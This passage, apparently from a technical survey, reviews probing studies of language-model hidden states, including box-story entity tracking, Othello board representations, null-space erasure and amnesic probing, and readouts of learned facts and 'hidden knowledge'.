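These tests did not cover every position and format. The probes at the box numbers in the instructions read only the last layer, which Tang and colleagues chose because accuracy at the final "the" was highest there. The best layer at the end of the text may not be the best in the middle. Their probes for whether an instruction adds or removes an object worked best around layers 5 to 10. Repeating the test at all layers would be a simple way to check whether the choice of layer matters.

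A state could also be spread over many tokens, with the key's location at one token and the apple's at another, so no single vector would contain the whole list. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports something similar for logic problems. Its probes read all the tokens of a problem statement, and in deeper models intermediate conclusions became readable across the whole statement. The probes at the box numbers partly test this possibility for the boxes, but none of the state probes combines several tokens.

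All of these probes are linear, so a nonlinear code at a single token remains possible too. There are also representations that no probe on one vector could use. Suppose the last token simply added up the tagged vectors of two pairs:

(key + tag 1) + (Box 3 + tag 1) + (apple + tag 2) + (Box 2 + tag 2).

If the key and the apple trade places, the total stays the same. A probe could recover from the total that the text mentions a key, an apple and two boxes, but not which object is in which box. This would produce high mention scores and low global scores, roughly as in CodeLlama, even though the separate vectors earlier in the text preserve every link between object and box. Real attention does more than add vectors, so this only illustrates how the pattern could arise.

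A shortage of training data may also explain part of the difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Tang and colleagues trained the probes on about 5,000 texts. If each text mentions about ten of the 100 objects, any one object appears in about 500 texts, or about 70 per box. But the local probes had about as few positive examples and did much better.

A more serious problem is that CodeLlama is bad at this task. In the setting that Tang and colleagues probed, it gave the exact contents of a non-empty box at most 28.5% of the time, and only 2.4% of the time after seven instructions for that box. A model that so often gets a single box wrong is unlikely to encode an accurate global state. Llama does better, but it was also probed without examples in the prompt, where its accuracy was between 26% and 56%. With two worked examples, its accuracy rose to 91.3% after one instruction and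 57.3% after seven. Global probes on Llama with those examples would be a much stronger test, although Tang and colleagues find signs that examples in the prompt can change the mechanism.

Failing to decode information doesn't prove that the model isn't using it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which vectors steered a model's output even though three kinds of readout, including a two-layer probe, could not decode the answer. This happened in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, so it is apparently uncommon.

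*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) also supports assembly on demand, using a different task in which stories in ordinary language describe a swap involving two boxes. It tests whether the model updates its whole representation of the situation at the swap or applies the swap when it retrieves the answer. The results favour the second hypothesis, as information about the swap passes through intermediate tokens and takes effect only at the readout.

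### Models trained to report every state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found finished states in models trained on a simpler version of the problem. The input is a series of rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model has to give the order of the objects after each one. They fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models and also trained some from scratch, using sequences of 100 rearrangements.

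There are several ways to compute the answers. A model could apply one rearrangement per layer, in which case the state after t rearrangements would be ready at layer t. Or it could combine neighbouring rearrangements first. With four rearrangements a₁ to a₄, this goes as follows:

1. At the first layer, position 2 combines a₁ and a₂, and position 4 combines a₃ and a₄.
2. At the second layer, position 4 combines the two results, which gives the effect of all four.

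Each additional layer doubles the stretch that a position covers. A probe for finished states in a sequence of 100 should give very different results under the two methods.

| Layer | States ready if the model applies one rearrangement per layer | States ready if each layer doubles the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 32% |
| 7 | 7% | 100% |

The accuracy of linear probes rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the models used the doubling method. Swapping hidden states between runs also supported this explanation. Some models used a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which halves the possible answers. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model.

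Neither study finds a model that goes through the events one at a time, but the end results differ. In the permutation models, the final layers contain the complete order of the objects at every position, while the middle layers do not. After the first layer, position 4 contains the combined effect of a₃ and a₄, a rule such as "whatever is in first place goes to third", which applies to any starting order. A probe for the current order would find little there, even though the model has already done part of the computation.

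### Why the results differ

Training is probably the main reason. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to output the full state after every rearrangement, which effectively tests the global state at every position. CodeLlama learned to predict the next word of ordinary text and code. After "Put the watch into Box 1", the next word is usually the start of another instruction, and predicting it doesn't require the contents of seven boxes.

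The tasks also differ. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models can do without updates because every instruction names the object it affects. A model can locate the key, for example, by finding the last instruction about it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* makes this idea precise. When each new value replaces the old one, one layer of idealised attention can find the current value by attending to the latest change. But under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can correctly track arbitrary rearrangements of five or more objects over sequences of every length.

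Kim and Schuster's instruction to "move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2" is closer to the harder case, since it doesn't name what moves. With an empty box available, three such instructions can swap the contents of two boxes: move the first box's contents to the empty one, the second's to the first, and then the stored contents to the second. A long enough series can therefore produce any rearrangement of six full boxes. Running the global probes on a good model with such stories would show whether a harder task makes the model keep a record. The study of swaps suggests that it might not, at least for short stories, because a model can handle one swap by redirecting the question from one box to the other.

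What a probe can show also depends on the model's architecture. Li and colleagues probed bidirectional encoders, which could encode a beaker's final state in the tokens that first describe it, without being asked about it. But even perfect probe accuracy at those tokens would not show that the encoder updates the state after each instruction, because it could combine all the instructions in parallel and represent only the final state.

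Some recurrent models have a running record built in. Gated DeltaNet, which newer models combine with attention, keeps a matrix S and updates it at every token. If we leave out its adjustable strengths, the update is

S(t) = (I − k kᵀ) S(t − 1) + k vᵀ,

where k is a vector of length one that could represent the key and v a vector that could represent its new box. Reading the matrix with k gives

kᵀ S(t) = kᵀ S(t − 1) − kᵀ S(t − 1) + vᵀ = vᵀ.

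The update replaces the old location with the new one. It changes nothing for an entity whose vector is at right angles to k, as a correct state requires. This does not show that a trained model uses the matrix this way. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained models directly on its tasks, and those with recurrent layers generalized fully to much longer sequences on all but the hardest level. Plain transformers did not generalize fully even on the easiest level.

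### What a post-conditioned probe is likely to find

In a pretrained left-to-right transformer, the vectors computed before a question probably contain bindings and events more often than finished states. If so, different readouts would make the same model look very different. The table covers the case where the box story has ended and every readout has enough training data.

| Readout | If the model keeps a linear record in its latest vector | If the model assembles states on demand |
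|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the key's box at the last full stop | Succeeds | Close to what simple guessing rules achieve |
| Probe for what each sentence does | May succeed | Succeeds |
| Decoder that combines all the sentences | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Probe at the end of a question about the key | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Only the first row distinguishes the two cases. Liu's decoder belongs in the third row, since a model that never updates entity states could supply all the information it needs. The fourth row is not post-conditioning, because the input includes the question.

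The distinction may also help explain why Gupta and Durrett's attention readout did so badly on recipes. The readout attends to the text only once, whereas Llama-7B needs several steps of attention to get from a box label to an object. If GPT stores links between ingredients and mixtures in a similar way, one step might find the word "butter" and its tag but never reach the mixture with the same tag. A readout with two or three steps could follow the link, but it would be doing part of the computation that the model itself does only when asked a question.

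## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe may read which box holds the key from a hidden state even though the model's answer depends on something else. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by editing hidden states and checking whether the output changes as predicted. They can replace a state with one from another text, erase the information that a probe reads, or push the state towards a different answer. The results vary a lot. Edits to a model trained on the board game Othello change its moves almost exactly as predicted. But BERT can predict words just as well after researchers erase information that a probe could easily read.

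### How readable information can go unused

Each later step of a transformer multiplies the hidden state h by a learned matrix M (leaving out normalisation). If M turns some vector v into zero, then

M(h + v) = Mh + Mv = Mh,

so the result is the same whether or not h contains v. A probe has its own weights and can still detect v. If v is the only record of the key's box and every later step ignores it in this way, the probe will find the box but the model's answer can't depend on it.

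Such information can be a by-product of something the model does need, such as a record of events from which the location can be inferred. It can also be left over from earlier use, because each layer adds to the hidden state and rarely removes what is already there.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) uses a toy experiment to test separately whether a network encodes an author's type and whether it uses that information. A small recurrent network learns from documents that each list ten statements by an author. Some authors believe only the statements in set A, some only those in set B, and some believe both sets. A linear classifier identified the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, which shows that the network encodes the type but not that it uses it. Andreas then started the network from the average hidden state of A-type documents,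 and it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. Without this change, only 31% of its documents fitted an A-type author.

### Swapping the vectors of a beaker

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on the beakers, but replaced only the vectors of a few words:

1. Encode a text that gives the starting contents and then empties the first beaker.
2. Encode a text with the same starting contents that empties the second beaker instead.
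3. Take the hidden states from the first text, but replace those at the description of the second beaker's starting contents with the ones from the second text.
4. Let the decoder write the next instruction, and check whether it avoids draining, pouring or mixing an empty beaker.

The table gives the percentage of instructions that would make sense if both beakers were empty, and the percentage that would make sense if the second beaker were empty.

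| Hidden states | T5, both empty | T5, second empty | BART, both empty | BART, second empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that empties the first beaker | 37.9 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| Text that empties the second beaker | 29.1 | 87.2 | 16.1 | 87.7 |
| Mixed | 75.4 | 84.5 | 57.7 | 64.8 |

The mixed states contain no instruction to empty the second beaker, so the decoder could get this information only from the replaced vectors. In T5, these had nearly the same effect as the instruction itself (84.5% against 87.2%). The effect was weaker in BART, perhaps because its decoder relies more on the vectors of the instructions. Even the unmixed states produce some instructions that are consistent with the states of both beakers, since an instruction can involve only other beakers.

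This is good evidence that the decoder uses something in the description's vectors. But because the swapped beaker was always empty, as Kim and Schuster point out, that something could be a simple mark for "emptied". The swap also replaces whole vectors, so it can't show that the decoder uses the same part of them as the linear probe. Li and colleagues add that it leaves open whether the model's mistakes come from mistakes in the encoded state. One could check this by looking at beakers where the probe reads the wrong contents and asking whether the next instruction fits those contents. (The experiment used computer-generated instructions, and models fine-tuned on them.)

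### Erasing what a probe reads

A more targeted edit removes only the part of a vector that a probe reads. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with a matrix P chosen so that

W(Ph) = 0

for every hidden state h, where W holds the weights of a linear probe. The vectors that W turns into zero form its null space, and P moves each h to the nearest point in that space. If W is a single row w of length one, the formula becomes

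Ph = h − (w · h)w.

Suppose the hidden state at an object's name has two numbers. The first is 3 if an instruction has removed the object and −3 if it hasn't, and the second is positive if the object is edible. The table shows what erasure with each of two probes does to two edible objects.

| Probe direction w | Removed object, (3, 2) | Object still there, (−3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
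| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.12, −0.16) | (−2.04, 2.72) |

As intended, erasing the direction (1, 0) makes the two states identical and leaves both objects classified as edible. The slanted direction (0.8, 0.6) also classifies both objects correctly, with scores of 3.6 and −1.2, but those scores depend partly on edibility. Erasing it leaves the two states easy to tell apart and makes the removed object look inedible. A model that used only the second number would now make a mistake, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had been using the record of removals.

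Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can give weight to the second number even when the first alone would give perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes trained to keep examples as far as possible from the boundary between labels. Training gives the second number some weight if it agrees with the label for the examples closest to the boundary, because doing so moves those examples further away. In their experiments, the more a property correlated with the main task, the more erasing it damaged the features needed for that task, until the classifier was guessing at random.

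Projecting out a probe's direction once is usually not enough, because other directions often contain some of the same information. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a new probe on the projected vectors, erase its direction too, and repeat until linear probes fail. They tested this on word vectors, using classifiers to distinguish words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Transformers also have nonlinear layers, so they might be able to use the remaining information.

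Extra rounds can do more damage. In the slanted-probe example, a second round would turn both states into (0, 0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed other relationships between words less.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used repeated projection to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased each property from the last layer's hidden states, then passed the edited states to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any erasure.

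| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions erased | Word prediction after erasure | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
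| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found phrase boundaries well, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by less than five. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure (rank correlation of about 0.09), although six cases are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

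The drop for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it seems, because erasing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states already cut accuracy to 12.3%.

Kumar and colleagues argue that amnesic probing can't show that a model uses a property, because erasing what a slanted probe finds may also damage features the model needs for other reasons. Erasing random directions doesn't control for this, since random directions have no particular connection to the task. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed the problem by supplying the erased labels as extra input and retraining the word-prediction step, which brought accuracy back to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations. But the retrained step may also have learned to compensate for other damage.

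The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer, and only when BERT can see the word. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, and erasing it from a middle layer had the largest effect. In the same setting, coarse parts of speech mattered most around layer 3, though probes read them best in the last layers. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest probe accuracy could therefore miss the layer where the model uses the information.

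### Reading an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% when they left a quarter of all possible games out of training.

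Li, Hopkins and colleagues then probed the hidden state at the latest move for the contents of all 64 squares, which together make up a global state. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer, while a probe with one hidden layer was wrong about 1.7% at its best layer. The researchers concluded that the model encodes the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if the current player is white. Then

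colour = m · t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the model stores m and t as separate numbers, no weighted sum of them gives their product. But a linear probe can read m directly, and a nonlinear one can learn to multiply.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

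Guessing the most likely content for each square at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirms the effect of the new labels and reports that the linear probe works even on a model with a single layer. Part of that success probably doesn't require tracking flips, since an unflipped disc still belongs to whoever placed it.

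A linear probe for entity states can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. For instance, if a model recorded a key's location as "the second box mentioned", a probe for box numbers might find little.

### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one disc in the hidden state. They adjusted h in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported the new board:

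h′ = h − α · ∂L/∂h.

L measures how far the probe's output is from the new board, and α sets the size of the step. Nanda and colleagues instead push the hidden state along the linear probe's direction d for the new label:

h′ = h + αd.

If the new board has N legal moves, the model's N most likely moves should be exactly those. The table gives the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves in the model's top N and legal moves missing from it.

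| Change to the board | No edit | Small steps with the nonlinear probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where small steps cut the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have learned the legal moves for such a board from any training game, so it must derive its predictions from the encoded squares. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the encoded squares than a drop in accuracy would be, because the edit has to produce a particular set of new moves.

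Othello is also a favourable case for finding a global state. The legal moves depend on the whole board, so training rewards the model for tracking the board after every turn.

### Unnatural states and spare copies

An edit can create a hidden state unlike any that a real text produces. In the two-number example, erasure sets the first number to 0, although it is always 3 or −3 in real texts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push hidden states outside their natural range. The change is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the model's behaviour. But it can activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and the resulting output may reveal little about how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk with a training objective that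 keeps edited states closer to natural ones. This objection is weaker for the Othello results, because a model that was merely disrupted would be unlikely to pick the right moves for the new board.

Editing information that the model does use may also have no effect on its output, because another copy survives. Li, Hopkins and colleagues show a case in which the layer after the edit changed the disc back, and they had to repeat the edit at later layers. Their best results came from editing five layers in a row, and Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several. BERT can recover erased information too. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

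A model may have several ways to reach the same answer. For positions in the second half of an Othello game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in that half, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The model therefore uses this representation late in the game, but it probably also has simpler rules for some moves.

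### The remove tag

Tang and colleagues used erasure to study how models handle instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". They trained a linear probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs, with the labels "does not exist", "exists" and "removed". One set of probes read the hidden state at the object's name ("jar"), and the other read it at the box number ("2").

The probes were more accurate at the box number than at the object name, but much of this advantage came from instructions that move objects. In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", both box numbers come after "apple", so a probe at "apple" can only guess which box loses the apple. Moves make up a third of the instructions, and a guess between two labels is wrong half the time, so probes at the object name should be wrong about 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the time. Without the moves, they were almost perfect.

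Tang and colleagues then projected one hidden state at a time onto the null space of the probe and let the model answer. If the model uses this "remove tag", erasing it should make the removed object reappear in the answer while the box's other objects stay. This happened in CodeLlama when they erased the tag at the object's name in the earlier layers. Erasing it at the box number, where the probes had scored better, had no effect on the removed object. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern.

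The failure at the box number is more convincing than most null results. Tang and colleagues also tried erasing the tag there at several layers of CodeLlama at once, and pushing the hidden state away from "removed" or towards "exists", but none of these edits worked. Edits at that token can work, because erasing the "exists" tag there made CodeLlama leave out an object that the instruction had put into a box. Erasing the "removed" tag at the name alone brings a removed object back, so any copy of that tag at the box number can't be enough to suppress the object.

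Erasure wasn't always this selective. When Tang and colleagues erased the "exists" tag at an object's name instead, CodeLlama often stopped listing the box's original objects too. In about 80% of these errors, it named an object that appeared immediately before or after the correct one in the text.

A tag at the object's name might record only that the object was removed, not which box it left. The model's next-word scores support this. Removing an object from a box that the question didn't ask about still made the object less likely relative to the others, though by less than removing it from the box in question. Such a tag would explain the shortcut described earlier, in which a model never lists a removed object, whichever box it came from.

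Tang and colleagues used this explanation to predict the errors with the hat, the pill and the peach. The predictions held for CodeLlama, which wrongly left out the object in 56% to 84% of its answers. For Llama 3.1, they held with the hat (49%) and the pill (27%) but not the peach (1%). Tang and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by erasing the tag at the object's name.

| Text | Errors corrected by erasure, CodeLlama | Errors corrected by erasure, Llama 3.1 |
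|---|---|---|
| Hat removed from a box that doesn't contain it | 66% | 59% |
| One of two pills removed | 73% | 74% |
| Peach removed, then put into another box | 24% | 50% |

The errors occur with unedited hidden states, so collateral damage and unnatural vectors can't explain them. Erasure links most of the hat and pill errors to the tag, although the figures are for the best layer in each case and may be slightly too high. Erasure helps CodeLlama less with the peach, probably because the model also has to identify which instruction came last. Llama's 50% for the peach means little because Llama made only about three errors in 300 texts.

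How the tag leads to the final answer is still mostly unknown. Tang and colleagues tested whether the model passes on the removed object's position in the text, as it does when it looks up what a box contains. They replaced the hidden states of the whole removal instruction with those from a text where the removed object was in a different position, but this produced the predicted answer only about 15% of the time.

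## Reading facts about an entity that the model learned in training

A fact such as Napoleon's birthplace comes from the model's training, unlike the key's location in the box story, which comes from the text. To read it, a researcher puts the entity's name in the transformer's input and gives the readout only the attribute, such as birthplace or population. Such facts stay the same from one text to the next, so a probe can also learn them from its own training labels and reuse them in the test.

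### Attributes from word vectors

Researchers were already reading facts from the vectors of names before transformers existed. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used word2vec, which gives each name one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Their vectors had 1,000 numbers each and came from 100 billion tokens of news. They took the attributes of 260 countries and 1,645 cities from Freebase, a public database of facts. They then trained a separate linear probe for each attribute and tested it only on countries or cities that were not in its training data.

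On yes-or-no attributes of countries, such as membership of an organization, the probes were right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for always giving the more common answer. A model given the database entries as input reached 96%. For numeric attributes, Gupta and colleagues ranked all the countries and measured how far the prediction was from the correct rank, as a share of the list, so a score of 0.07 means that a typical prediction was off by 7% of the list.

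| Attribute | Probe | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Numeric ISO country code | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The numeric ISO country code works as a natural control task. The codes follow a roughly alphabetical order, so the words near a country's name in the news carry little information about them, and the probe did worse than the average.

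Calling codes follow geography, though they look just as arbitrary. Codes that start with 2 belong to Africa, those with 3 to southern and eastern Europe, and those with 4 to western and northern Europe. A probe trained on other African countries' codes can therefore predict that an unseen country's code starts with 2 if it can read "Africa" from the country's vector, even if the vector doesn't contain the code itself.

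The location errors suggest something similar. The probe put Nauru and French Polynesia, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius are. It may have detected that they were small tropical islands and given them the location of better-known ones.

### Estimating how much a model knows

A transformer computes a name's vector from the tokens and their context, so the procedure has a few more steps. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, use it to predict how many questions about an entity a model will answer correctly:

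1. Put the name into a neutral sentence, "This document describes Napoleon". The opening words keep the name out of the first position, where hidden states are often unusual.
2. Save the hidden states at the last token of the name. GPT-2 splits this name into "N", "ap" and "oleon", and in a left-to-right model only the last of these can reflect the whole name.
3. Take three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up, rescale each number to between 0 and 1, and average the layers into one vector z.
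4. Compute σ(θ · z), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and θ is the only thing that training adjusts.

The probe predicts the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly. The dataset has 3,472 entities with an average of 5.3 questions each, and no entity appears in both training and test. Across six models, the predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.58 to 0.68. The correlation was 0.50 to 0.63 for the same kind of probe on the output of the last attention step, and only 0.25 to 0.32 for views of the entity's Wikipedia page.

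A correlation of 0.68 means that the predictions account for about 46% of the variation between entities. The probe can't identify which facts the model lacks. It might predict that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but it can't predict whether the model can name his military academy.

Page views are a somewhat weak comparison, because a few famous entities have enormous numbers of them. Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of popularity, with a threshold. Their probe still did better, but only slightly better (0.66 against 0.65) in predicting the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B.

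A bigger concern is that the probe might recognize only the type of entity. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions about films on average and 20% of questions about villages, half of the entities are films, and the share varies within each type with a standard deviation of 20 points. A probe that predicts 60% for every film and 20% for every village would then have a correlation of

20 / √(20² + 20²) = 0.71

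with the actual shares, although it can't distinguish one film from another. The real probes probably do something like this to some extent. When Gottesman and Geva translated the hidden states into scores for words in the vocabulary, the words that raised the prediction included "Senator", "Players" and "Movie". The models did know more than average about examples of politicians, sports teams and films. Reporting the correlation separately within each type would show how much of the score goes beyond this.

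The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the probe reads information about the particular entity. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one entity at a time, and reused the original probe. The model's share of correct answers about these entities rose by 16 points on average, and the share the probe predicted rose by 18. Each entity's name and type were the same before and after fine-tuning, so neither can explain the change.

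### The case for hidden knowledge

For other entities in the same experiment, the model unexpectedly got worse at answering questions while the probe's predictions hardly moved. For 85 entities with a large drop, accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, but the average prediction went from 46% to 49%. Gottesman and Geva then copied the name's hidden states from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between. This raised accuracy by 24 points, almost back to its original level. Evidently the facts were still in the vectors, but the later layers had stopped turning them into answers.

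A model has hidden knowledge, as researchers use the term, when a readout of its internal vectors ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably than its output probabilities do. In tests on three open-weight models answering from memory, the average relative gap between the two was 40%. In some cases the internal score identified the answer perfectly, but the model did not produce it in 1,000 attempts.

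Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, found a gap between the economic statistics that open models write and those that a linear model predicts from their hidden states. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and trained the linear model on the hidden state of the last token, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. The data covered regions of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the EU, and about 2,000 American companies. For the county data, no U.S. state had counties in both the training and test sets.

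The written answers matched or beat the linear model on common statistics such as population and unemployment, but the linear model was substantially better on rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. Buckmann and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well each method ranked the places or companies. For the language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the linear model's correlation was on average 0.16 higher than that of the written answers across the county and company data. The linear model also beat the written answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that could work through the estimate before answering.

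This sentence names the statistic, so the language model can compute an answer specific to it. Buckmann and colleagues also tried giving the language model only the name of the region or company, which is closer to post-conditioning. The linear model then did worse for regions, but about equally well on most company statistics.

The comparison favours the linear model in two ways. It learns from true values for other counties, whereas the written answer relies on the language model's memory. (Buckmann and colleagues tried adding a few examples to the prompt, but the plain sentence worked best on average.) The written answers also tended to repeat a few values, which makes it hard to rank thousands of counties. A single number discards any uncertainty in the language model's probabilities, so averaging many sampled answers might close part of the gap. The results show that the vectors contain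 useful information about a county's economy, but not that they contain the overdue mortgage rate itself.

### What hidden states add to other information

One can combine everything available in the output and then add the hidden states, instead of comparing a probe with one kind of output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) does this for two cybersecurity tasks. One is multiple choice. In the other, the model has to give the catalogue identifier for an attack technique or software weakness from its description. An answer to this second task counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that isn't in the catalogue.

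Their baseline combines five sources: the chosen option or identifier, the form of the answer, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, including token probabilities and how well repeated answers agree. A separate linear classifier scores each source, and another combines the scores. They then add the score of a linear probe on the hidden state about 70% of the way up the model. This resembles conditional probing, except that it combines scores instead of vectors.

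The results are AUROC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model and task | Output and prompt | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
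| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states improve the results in every case, but the probe's score is a poor predictor of how much. The probe scores highest on the identifiers, where the gain is smallest. On multiple choice with Qwen, it scores 0.829, almost the same as the generation signals alone (0.826).

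The gain also depends heavily on what the baseline includes. In the last row, the baseline contained the text of the chosen option but not the explanation that Llama usually wrote with it. Including the explanation lowered the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the generation signals had a much larger effect. For Qwen on multiple choice, it lowered the baseline to 0.568 and raised the apparent gain from hidden states to 0.257, although the combined score got worse. A study that compared its probe only with the wording of questions and answers could therefore report a large amount of hidden knowledge that could already be read from the model's own probabilities.

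*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares its probe with a baseline of this narrower kind, which uses features of the question but none of the output. The probe reads the hidden state just before the first word of the answer and predicts whether the answer will be right. On the paper's own 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best question-only classifier by only 2.4 percentage points. On obscure facts from before the model's training cutoff, it did 2.5 points worse than the classifier. The next table gives the margins on two standard sets of factual questions, sampled so that half of the answers were right.

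| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 points | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

The larger Qwen model did hardly better than the smaller one, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama refuses far more often, and a probe could score well by detecting upcoming refusals, but Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points with refusals excluded. The study suggests that Llama's later training is responsible, because one stage taught it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. That training would favor internal representations of whether the model can answer correctly.

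These margins are good evidence that Llama's vectors contain information about what the model knows that a simple classifier can't get from the question. The model's output may contain the same information, since the baseline didn't include it. Some of the margin could also come from how well known the entity is, which a classifier trained on a few hundred questions can hardly learn from a name.

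A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting whether the model has recalled something about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides false answers into those that draw on what the model associates with the subject and those that don't. For example, a model that has learned a good deal about a painter might name the city where she worked instead of the one where she was born. The hidden states for this first kind of false answer largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detectors fail. The hidden states for the second kind form separate clusters, which makes these answers easy to detect. A probe's high overall score could therefore come mostly from questions about unfamiliar subjects.

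The choice of false statements also matters, because if they are absurd, a probe can succeed by detecting that they are unusual. Servedio (2025) objects that much of the evidence that hidden states encode truthfulness comes from artificial datasets, and builds a more realistic dataset of plausible true and false statements.

The evidence supports a modest form of hidden knowledge. Gottesman and Geva's copying experiment shows that, at least after fine-tuning has disturbed a model, its vectors can still contain facts that its answers no longer do. Hidden states add little to predictions of whether an ordinary answer is right when the baseline already makes full use of the output. Their advantage tends to be larger when they are compared with a single written answer or with the question alone.

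### Facts that come from the probe's labels

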